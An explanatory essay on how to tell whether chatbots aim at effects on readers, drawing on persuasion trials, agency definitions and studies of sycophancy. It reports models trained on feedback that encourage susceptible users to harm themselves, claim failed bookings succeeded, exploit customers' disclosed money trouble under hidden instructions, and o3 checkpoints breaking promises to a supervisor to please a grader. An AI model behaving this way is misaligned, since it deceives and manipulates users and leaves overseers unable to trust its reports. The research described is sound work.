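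62.7p − 41.4p = 21.3p

or about £325 across the 1,528 people. The same subtraction gives the canvassers 6.6 pence, and the AI's lead over them is 14.7 pence. The lead has two parts, since the AI got 6 per cent more of its audience to give something, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more each.

Randomly assigned groups can still differ slightly by chance, so Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusted for age, political leaning, earlier support for the charity and willingness to donate. The model also allowed for differences between individual persuaders. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's effect ran from 16.6 to 26.0 pence, which puts the estimate almost nine standard errors above zero.

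About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. The conversation had prompted a donation that day, but there is no sign that it turned people into regular donors.

### What an instruction leaves open

In all these persuasion experiments, the researchers told the models which effect to produce, and in the petition experiments they also told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade. The results show that replies can have these effects, but not that the models would try to produce them without being told to. For example, Claude's success with Save the Children does not show that it would bring up the charity with someone who had asked for a pasta recipe. Even if an instruction gives a chatbot a goal, that goal may not be the chatbot's own desire.

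In the control conversations, models talked about recycling and did not ask anyone to sign a petition. This doesn't show that they lacked a desire to persuade, because the researchers had given them another topic. A better experiment would let a model discuss the petition's subject with no instruction to persuade and test whether it pushed readers towards one side. Hackenburg and colleagues note that ordinary political conversations with chatbots can shift people's views, but such a shift might be a side effect of how the model usually explains things.

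The size of a persuasive effect is little help in telling whether a system chose its words to produce that effect. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Such a system chooses its words for their expected effect on the reader, which is close to what the dispositional theory describes. Yet this selection added only 0.63 points to the persuasive effect on average with models from the leading developers, and 2.32 points with open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves.

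Both versions of each model had instructions to persuade, so the comparison doesn't test a system with an aim against one without. But it shows that adding a mechanism that selects replies for their effect may barely change that effect. It would have been very hard to tell from the participants' ratings alone which version they had talked to.

### When the effect does not appear

Chatbot replies that should work sometimes don't. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Texting another student reduced loneliness, but chatting with the AI reduced it no more than journaling did. Students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with either kind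 of partner, according to Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot*, so a lack of use does not explain the chatbot's result.

This is no evidence that the chatbot lacked a desire to relieve loneliness, because it may have wrongly believed that a lonely student needs daily warmth and interest. The result casts doubt on that belief. The researchers had expected something similar. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, said they thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student. The failure would count against the desire only if there were reason to think that the chatbot knew its messages would not help and had something better to offer.

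Other research leaves open whether there is an effect. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants and finds no significant reduction in loneliness. It estimates a fall of 0.67 standard deviations, with an interval from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23. That range is compatible with a very large benefit, no effect or serious harm. Some of the systems in the review were also robots rather than chatbots.

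An attempt can also fail because the method is poor. In one part of the 2025 persuasion experiments, researchers told a model to use made-up information. It made somewhat more inaccurate claims than a model with the usual instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. If a chatbot invented evidence because it wanted to win people over, and was no more persuasive as a result, that would show only that inventing evidence had not helped.

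## Test whether replies change to secure the effect

A chatbot whose long, even-tempered prose makes readers drowsy does not necessarily want them drowsy. The drowsiness may be a side effect, which the prose regularly produces but is not aimed at. Counting drowsy readers cannot show whether the chatbot wants the effect, but changing what produces it might. Suppose long prose stopped working and short rhymes made readers drowsy instead. A chatbot that wanted drowsy readers would start writing rhymes once it learned this, while one that was merely long-winded would keep writing long prose.

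The same reasoning applies to the woman with the interview. If the chatbot aims to calm her, it should change its reply when only a different one would calm her, keep trying while she is still worried, and stop when she is calm. Stopping is weak evidence on its own, because almost any chatbot stops when a user types "good night". The chatbot might also keep checking on her after she is calm, if it wanted her to stay calm until morning.

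Persistence is better evidence if the system varies its method. A chatbot that suggests slow breathing five times in a row may only be repeating itself. One that tries breathing, then a fact about sleep, then a joke looks more as if it is trying to achieve something, although a model that has learned to avoid repetition might do this too. Refusals are a good place to look for persistence. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an AI agent that pressed a software maintainer, who refused.

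### Acting differently when actions work differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does based on what it observes. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

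To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues use two sorts of variable. An ordinary variable records what happens, such as *D* for an action and *X* for its result. Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism, written *D̃* or *X̃*, which fixes how it depends on its causes. *X̃* might be the fact that gentle replies calm this reader four times in five. The mechanism of an action is the policy behind it. Holding every other mechanism fixed, the system adapts to *X̃* if

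P(*D̃* | do(*X̃* = *x*)) ≠ P(*D̃* | do(*X̃* = *x′*))

for some pair of settings *x* and *x′*. Kenton and colleagues then consider what happens when someone cuts the causal links. If the action no longer affected anything, an agent would have no reason to adapt, so the adaptation should disappear. And an agent values an outcome for its own sake if it still adapts to that outcome's mechanism when the outcome has no further effects.

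Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Setting off to the right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and setting off to the left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that it slips three times in four, since slipping will then carry it to the right. If its chance of getting cheese no longer depended on where it landed, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. It cared about its position only as a means to cheese.

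One can ask the same about the woman's calm. Suppose the chatbot learns that she has taken a sleeping pill that will work whether or not she is calm. If it then stops fitting its replies to what calms her, it wanted her calm only so that she would sleep. An observer who did not record her sleep would have missed this. Kenton and colleagues point out that what looks like a final goal depends on which variables the model includes.

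A thermostat is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process adapts to whatever earns reward, but the resulting policy is generally fixed.

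A chatbot may be more of an agent than the thermostat even though its parameters normally stay fixed while it talks to people. If it reads that something works differently from usual and then replies differently, it seems to have adapted in the relevant sense. A critic could object that it is still one fixed function with a longer input, and that a thermostat with a switch marked "heater reversed" would do as well. That is true, but the switch handles only the one change its designer foresaw. The more unforeseen changes a system handles, the less plausible it is that somebody prepared a response to each.

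Kenton and colleagues' discussion of recommendation systems is also relevant to training on human feedback, where a model often stands in for the people who rate replies. They consider a system rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. Earlier work had judged this design safe because it gave the system no incentive to change anyone's real opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers commonly build such models from data on how past users reacted. If those users had reacted differently, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the system would have recommended different things. By the same argument, training with artificial raters can still fit replies to human reactions if those raters learned from human ratings.

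### Which outcomes a choice depends on

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) asks which results of an action were the agent's reasons for choosing it. Its informal test is to imagine that another action would also be certain to cause the result. If that would make the other action just as good for the agent as the one it chose, the agent intended the result.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would. Similarly, a chatbot might foresee that a kind reply will bring the woman back the next time she cannot sleep, without sending the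 reply for that reason.

The formal version compares the policy that the agent follows, *π*, with another that it could have followed, *π′*. Let *Y* be a set of outcomes and *U* the agent's utility, which measures how good the result is by the agent's own standards. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if there is a *π′* for which

E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π′*, with *Y* fixed as *π* would have made it]

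and no smaller set of outcomes, fixed in no smaller set of circumstances, would satisfy this. E stands for the expected value.

Suppose a gentle reply would calm the woman with probability 0.8 and a brief one with probability 0.3. The chatbot values her calm at 1 and subtracts 0.1 for the gentle reply because it takes longer to write. The gentle reply is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the brief one 0.3, so the chatbot sends the gentle one. If the brief reply would leave her just as calm as the gentle one, it would be worth 0.8 and the chatbot would send it instead, so her calm was the reason for the gentle reply. The gentle reply also keeps her screen lit for longer. If the brief reply kept the screen lit for just as long, it would still be worth only 0.3 and the chatbot would still send the gentle one, so the longer screen time is a side effect.

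The requirement about circumstances excludes calm that would have come anyway. If 30 of 100 readers would grow calm after either reply, the chatbot doesn't intentionally calm those 30 by sending the gentle one. Ward and colleagues make a similar point about a recommendation system whose user falls asleep with the app still playing. The system gets credit for the viewing time but didn't intentionally cause it, because the video would have kept playing no matter what the system recommended.

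An agent can also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but would not give for any one of these benefits alone. To make her stop giving, someone may have to guarantee her more than one of them whether or not she gives. So a chatbot that keeps soothing a reader who is already calm may still have wanted her calm, along with something else that the soothing achieves.

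### Reading intentions from behaviour

Because observers rarely know an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, under which a system intends an outcome if its policy changes when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and departs from its default policy only for something strictly better. Without those conditions, the behavioural definition can attribute an intention to any system whose output changes, and language models change their output for many reasons.

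In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to collect a coin, which was always at the far right end during training. When researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. So collecting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran there. Agents that had trained with coins in varied places changed course for the coin. A chatbot's training could be like the original game, with soothing words corresponding to the end of the level and calm readers to the coin.

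Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin if the user was not allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana.

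These demonstrations use only a handful of exchanges. The ambulance case is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Frankish could say that a player of the chat game would make the same change, since it is unhelpful to tell people to call an ambulance that is already coming. The banana case shows GPT-4 pursuing an outcome with some flexibility, but researchers had chosen that outcome for it.

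Ward and colleagues describe a case where their test goes wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the new sentence named it, or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new sentence. Either way, the sentence was supposed only to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also changed GPT-4's beliefs or priorities.

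### A test with two hundred readers

A better test would use two replies that are equally good as conversation. Suppose facts calm 100 anxious readers and sympathy calms another 100, and a chatbot sends facts to 90 of the first group and sympathy to 90 of the second. Choosing at random would match about half of the readers, so the chatbot is clearly responding to something about them.

But the system may be copying each reader's style rather than responding to what calms them. If people whom facts calm write in short, precise sentences, and those whom sympathy calms write at length about their feelings, copying would work just as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers give the system a note saying that sympathy calms the first group after all. The numbers in this example are invented.

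| System | First group, before the note | First group, after the note | Second group, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 90 facts, 10 sympathy | 15 facts, 85 sympathy | 10 facts, 90 sympathy |
| Goes on matching style | 90 facts, 10 sympathy | 88 facts, 12 sympathy | 10 facts, 90 sympathy |

The system that switches looks more like one that aims at calm than the style-matcher does, but it will calm fewer people because the note is false. If the right kind of reply calms 80 per cent of readers and the wrong kind 50 per cent, the system that switches calmed 77 of the first group before the note and would calm about 55 after it. The style-matcher would still calm about 76. Researchers could discover this without upsetting anybody by recording which reply the system chose and not sending it.

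The system might have taken the note as a hint to write something sympathetic. To check this, the researchers should try another note that mentions sympathy but not calm, such as one saying that sympathy makes these readers type faster. If 25 of the 100 then got sympathy, that would be an increase of 15, compared with 75 for the original note. The remaining 60 would be due to what the original note said about calm. This also deals with the problem of the nervous tennis player, because a system that just picks up words from its instructions would react to both notes in the same way.

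A failure to switch can also mislead. The system may not have believed the note, which researchers can test by asking it, in a separate task, to predict how such readers will react. Or it may want to alarm people but wrongly think that facts alarm the first group, so it would keep sending them facts, as the style-matcher does. Another note correcting that mistake would distinguish the two systems, because only the one that wants to alarm people should then try sympathy.

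If the system switches replies as expected, its choice depends on what calms people, which is the disposition the belief-relative theory requires. That disposition could still have come from an instruction to keep customers calm, so researchers should leave out any such instruction if they want to test what the chatbot is disposed to do by default.

### Agents that programmers built to change minds

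Some programs label each message with its aim. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) describes agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which each agent has beliefs, goals and plans. The labels on their messages come from an older language, KQML. An agent uses "tell" to change the receiver's beliefs and "achieve" to change the receiver's goals.

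The approach goes back to Cohen and Perrault, who in 1979 treated speaking as an action that one can reason about like any other. They described informing and requesting by their preconditions and effects, stated as what the speaker and hearer believe, want and can do. In Labrou and Finin's later definition of "tell" for KQML, the sender must believe something and know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes it. The act is complete when the receiver knows that the sender believes it. This is closer to uptake than to persuasion, because the receiver can know what the sender believes and still disagree.

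Vieira and colleagues explain why such definitions are hard to apply. Any program can send a message labelled "tell", but nobody has a general method for finding out what an arbitrary program believes or intends. Old software with a KQML interface might send correct-looking messages without having anything that deserves to be called a belief. AgentSpeak gives "belief" a precise meaning within the language, so one can check what an agent believes, but the definition applies only to AgentSpeak agents.

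These agents can pass the test for aim within limits. An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger and a context in which it applies, and the failure of one plan can trigger another. A programmer could therefore write an agent that tells another agent something, checks whether it now believes it, and tries another way if not. But if receivers began to disbelieve any message that arrived before noon, the agent would keep sending messages in the morning unless one of its plans covered the case. As with the thermostat, the programmer does much of the adapting. The label on a message records its purpose, which is useful to other programs, but it isn't evidence that the agent would do anything else if the message failed.

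### CICERO and its plans

Meta's CICERO combined a planner with a language model to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate and coordinate their moves. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it was the first AI agent to play the game at a human level. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

Meta explains that at each point CICERO used the board and the conversation so far to model what the other players were likely to do. It then used its plan to control the language model that wrote its messages. The researchers took a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on internet text and fine-tuned it on more than 40,000 games between people. They automatically labelled the messages in those games with the corresponding moves, so that the model could learn to write messages that fitted a given plan.

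CICERO's messages therefore depended on what it planned to do. If it had planned to support France instead of attacking it, it would probably have written to France differently. This dependence alone doesn't show that CICERO chose its words for their effect on France, just as a station departure board that changes with the timetable doesn't show that the board is trying to influence passengers.

Meta says that CICERO might reassure an ally about its intentions in conversation. To test whether it aimed at the ally's trust, one would have to keep its planned moves the same and vary what the ally found reassuring. One ally might want an exact list of moves, and another a friendly word. CICERO could at least have responded to failure, because it inferred players' beliefs and intentions from what they wrote. A suspicious answer could have changed its forecast of the ally's next move, and therefore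 its plan and its next message. If it did respond in this way, it was most likely seeking the ally's cooperation on the board, since it would have had no reason to reassure an ally whose worry made no difference to the game.

### Models that learned which users to encourage

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on the reactions of simulated users, without writing a plan for it. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down, adjusted the model accordingly, and repeated the process.

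In one setting, users wrote to a chatbot therapist about problems such as smoking, gambling or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to carry on. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them while advising the others properly. It could usually distinguish the two groups from a short description of the user's character, which suggested that the person either was gullible or made their own decisions.

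Williams and colleagues then changed the clue. In one version, susceptible users differed from the others only in their favourite colour, which was red rather than blue. The model learned to target them even faster than when the description mentioned gullibility. In another version, all users began with identical messages, so the model could tell the two groups apart only by how they answered. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users.

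This looks like a system that gives each person whatever will win them over, but in the colour experiment a simpler rule such as "encourage people who like red" would be enough. To tell the two apart, someone could tell the trained model that a particular user who likes red hates flattery. The model should change its reply if it is aiming at a good rating, but not if it has learned only the rule. Williams and colleagues didn't run this test. The version with identical openings is somewhat better evidence that the model was aiming at a good rating, because the model had to use the user's own responses, but it could still have learned a rule about which responses call for encouragement.

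Another of their settings shows how closely training can resemble the pursuit of an outcome. Users asked for help with a booking, and the booking software always failed. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers removed conversations that another model judged harmful from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to get good ratings by talking users out of booking instead. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, though, it was the training process that adapted. The result doesn't show whether a single trained model would have changed its method in the middle of a conversation.

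In the setting closest to the woman's case, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model's reward depended partly on what users did after reading its reply. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, because harmful choices don't reliably leave people in a good mood.

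Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply, and they found that it tended to justify whatever training had rewarded. That is a reason not to take the reasoning at face value, as a sign that the model wanted its users to be well and was badly mistaken about how to help them.

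None of these users were real, so the experiment didn't measure effects on actual readers. This matters less for judging desire than for judging harm, because a model can be disposed to influence people before it has interacted with any. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model's methods would work on real people.

### Customers who mention a weakness

A later study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models a commercial goal and varied what the customer disclosed. It used 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. The researchers first asked each model to make each decision 20 times without a goal, and kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then gave the model an instruction, hidden from the customer, to steer the customer to the other option. If the model recommended that option more often, the instruction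 was the likely reason.

They also paired customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and a statement that money was not an issue. They counted how often a reply used the disclosed situation to push the goal, and calculated

(rate with goal − rate without goal, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the others)

This removes any increase in pushing that has nothing to do with vulnerability. The whole collection came to 619,600 replies.

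Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the chosen option rose from 13.9 per cent without a goal to 54.1 per cent with one. Mentioning distress raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more than saying one was calm (95 per cent interval 5.2 to 8.2). Mentioning money trouble raised it by 10.4 points (8.3 to 12.4). Having nobody to talk to made no difference. Exploitation was 3.4 points lower for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for those who claimed to know it well, so not every sign of weakness increased it.

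One model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, whatever the instruction. It may have cared more about giving customers sound advice than about obeying the company, or it may have learned to ignore instructions of this kind. Testing an instruction that agrees with the customer's interest would distinguish the two explanations.

The replies of the models that did push depended on the goal and on the customer, which a fixed habit could not produce. It is less clear that these models chose their arguments because they expected them to work. In one conversation, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a 150-dollar voucher and a 420-dollar refund. The assistant recommended the refund every time when it had no goal, but with the goal it recommended the voucher and gave her lack of money as the reason. That argument is so bad that a customer who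 thought about it would take the refund.

Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether such arguments persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success.

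Researchers could test the airline assistant in a similar way to the chatbot with two hundred readers. They could tell it that customers who have admitted to money trouble become suspicious when an assistant brings it up, and usually take the refund. If the assistant was trying to get the customer to accept the voucher, it should then stop mentioning her finances and argue from something else, such as the places she could fly to. If it had only learned to work personal details into a sales pitch, it would probably keep mentioning them.

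## Separate the effect on the reader from approval and from the text itself

A chatbot that switches from facts to sympathy when sympathy calms readers better may want them to be calm. But people tend to like replies that calm them, so the chatbot may want their approval instead. Or it may only want to write text that fits the conversation, since a sensible answer to someone who likes facts contains facts.

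A reply can calm the reader, win the reader's approval, or fit the conversation, and any of these can happen without the others. A reader can calm down but still complain about the reply's tone, or praise the reply but still lie awake. A reply can also fit the conversation even if the reader falls asleep before it arrives.

### Why ordinary conversations rarely tell them apart

One reply usually serves all three outcomes. The reply about the interview was a good text that was likely to calm the woman and earn her thanks, so a chatbot with any of the three desires could have sent it.

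Timing also makes it hard to tell approval from the effect on the reader. Approval often comes in her next message, while the effects that matter most to her may come days later, when nobody is recording them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small language model to advise shoppers. A larger model played the customer and judged one version's advice at the end of the conversation and the other's after learning how the simulated purchase had turned out.

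Two hundred people then tried one of the two versions. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. In the table, a purchase scores −1 if the item failed the requirement and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one. Buying nothing scores 0.

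| When the judge rated the advice in training | First rating | Second rating | Average value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two versions would have seemed equally good to anyone who saw only the first ratings. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

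Both versions learned from ratings, so even the better adviser may have been aiming for approval, in the form of the rating a shopper gives once she knows the facts, rather than for shoppers to get what they needed. To tell these aims apart, one would need purchases whose faults the shopper never discovers.

### A worrying symptom

A better case is one where a desire for approval, a desire to affect the reader and a desire to write a good text each predict a different reply. Suppose a user writes that a mole on her back has changed colour, and that she is sure it is nothing. A flattering reply praises her for keeping a cool head and agrees with her. A candid reply tells her that a changing mole is sometimes cancer and that she should show it to a doctor this week. An exhaustive reply explains every common cause, accurately and in good order, and mentions doctors near the end.

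| Reply | Rating she would give it | Chance that she sees a doctor | Rank by conversational standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.2 | Third |
| Candid | 0.5 | 0.7 | Second |
| Exhaustive | 0.4 | 0.3 | First |

A chatbot that wants the reader's approval should send the flattering reply, one that wants the reader to see a doctor should send the candid reply, and one that wants only to write the best text should send the exhaustive reply. But the exhaustive reply may not be the best text, because Grice also warned speakers against saying more than the conversation needs. If the candid reply were the best text, sending it would not show whether the chatbot wanted to write well or wanted the reader to see a doctor.

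A chatbot may also want more than one of these things. Suppose it gives weight *w* to her seeing a doctor and 1 − *w* to her rating. The replies are then worth

candid: 0.7*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.2*w*

flattering: 0.2*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.7*w*

The candid reply is worth more when *w* is above 4/9 (about 0.44), so a chatbot that sends it may still care a good deal about being liked. The exhaustive reply does worse than the candid one on both counts, so no mixture of these two desires would lead a chatbot to send it.

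These predictions assume that the chatbot believes the numbers. If it thought that praise gave people the confidence to book an appointment, the flattering reply could come from a desire that she see a doctor.

The flattering reply would probably stop her worrying, so it could reflect a desire to calm her as well as a desire for her approval. To tell these desires apart, we need a reply that calms people but annoys them. If the mark really were a freckle, a curt "That's a freckle. Go to bed" might do both.

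### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that wins approval. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

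The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback.

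The episode supports the view that the training favoured users' approval. When approval counted for more, the replies moved towards what users approve of. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is also evidence against the model having a strong desire for readers to be better off, since urging an angry person to act on impulse seldom helps them. However, the model might have misjudged the effect of its replies.

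But it doesn't show that the model wanted approval. A model that had merely acquired a habit of praising people would have behaved much the same way.

### How training favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how such a shift can arise. They analyse an idealised form of training on human feedback, in which the trained model sends reply *y* to message *x* with probability

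*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

Here *π*₀ is the probability before this training, and *r* is the reward, which stands in for the rating. *β* sets how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model starts out sending the flattering reply about the mole 10 per cent of the time, the candid one 30 per cent and the exhaustive one 60 per cent. If the rewards are the ratings in the table and *β* is 5, the formula gives:

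| Reply | Before training | Probability × exp(5 × rating) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 10% | 9.00 | 53% |
| Candid | 30% | 3.65 | 21% |
| Exhaustive | 60% | 4.43 | 26% |

The chance that the user sees a doctor falls from 41 per cent to 33 per cent. The formula has a term for what the model was already likely to write, which partly reflects how people write in such conversations, and a term for approval, but none for what happens to the user afterwards. Whether she sees a doctor affects the result only if raters reward replies that make a visit more likely.

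Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement with a mistaken user more common exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(*β* × *r*) among the replies the model already gives. If the model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, the training has little agreement to amplify.

They then measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion or the question "Are you sure?" For each one, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

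A model that wanted only high ratings might still correct most mistaken users. A single candid reply is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot cares about anything besides ratings. The useful cases are those where the chatbot has reason to expect candour to lower its ratings.

### When readers approve of what does them no good

Approval and other effects on real readers can move in opposite directions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than the people did. The comparison included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51 per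 cent of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic or critical.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also became 25 to 62 per cent more convinced they were in the right, and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

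A chatbot that wanted people to make up with their friends would have a reason not to flatter them, while one that wanted good ratings would have a reason to do so. But flattery also makes readers feel justified, and a chatbot might want that for its own sake. Chatbots may also give supportive replies because conversations about personal trouble usually go that way in their training text. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers chose which kind of reply each participant received.

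Users who dislike flattery would help researchers distinguish a desire to affect the reader from a desire for approval. Suppose a man says he always marks a chatbot down for taking his side, though he admits it cheers him up. A chatbot that wants his approval should criticise him, while one that wants him to feel justified should still take his side. A chatbot that wants only to write a fitting text might also criticise him, since he has in effect asked it to. To distinguish this desire from the desire for approval, researchers could put the information about his ratings in training documents instead of in his message.

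### Changing what a model believes about approval

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used training documents in this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.

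Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. A checkpoint from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and act accordingly. The note about which readers are calmed by sympathy could cause the same problem, so training that information into the model instead would improve that test too.

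This is much stronger evidence of a desire for approval than flattery is, because the late checkpoint's behaviour followed its beliefs about what would earn approval. But the approval came from a grader rather than a reader, and a grader might reward the candid reply about the mole even though the user dislikes it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may think about graders in coding tasks but, in ordinary chat, rely on habits about what satisfies users.

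One could repeat the experiment with the mole. One copy of a chatbot would be trained on documents in which graders reward health advice that gets people to a doctor, and another on documents in which graders reward advice that leaves people content. If the first copy sent the candid reply and the second sent the flattering one, the chatbot would seem to want the grader's approval. If both sent the candid reply, and both had learned what their graders reward, it would be more plausible that the chatbot wants the user to see a doctor.

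### What past replies achieved

Some philosophers would look at a chatbot's history as well as at what it is disposed to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions or results. Such a function comes from history. Hearts both pump and thump, but their function is to pump, because pumping by earlier hearts explains why animals have hearts today. Similarly, on these theories, a system wants the outcome whose past production explains why it behaves as it does.

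Training on human feedback gives a chatbot this sort of history. If it praises the user with the mole, it does so because similar praise earned high ratings. If the raters judged only the words, users' visits to a doctor don't help explain the praise. Approval therefore seems to be the relevant outcome.

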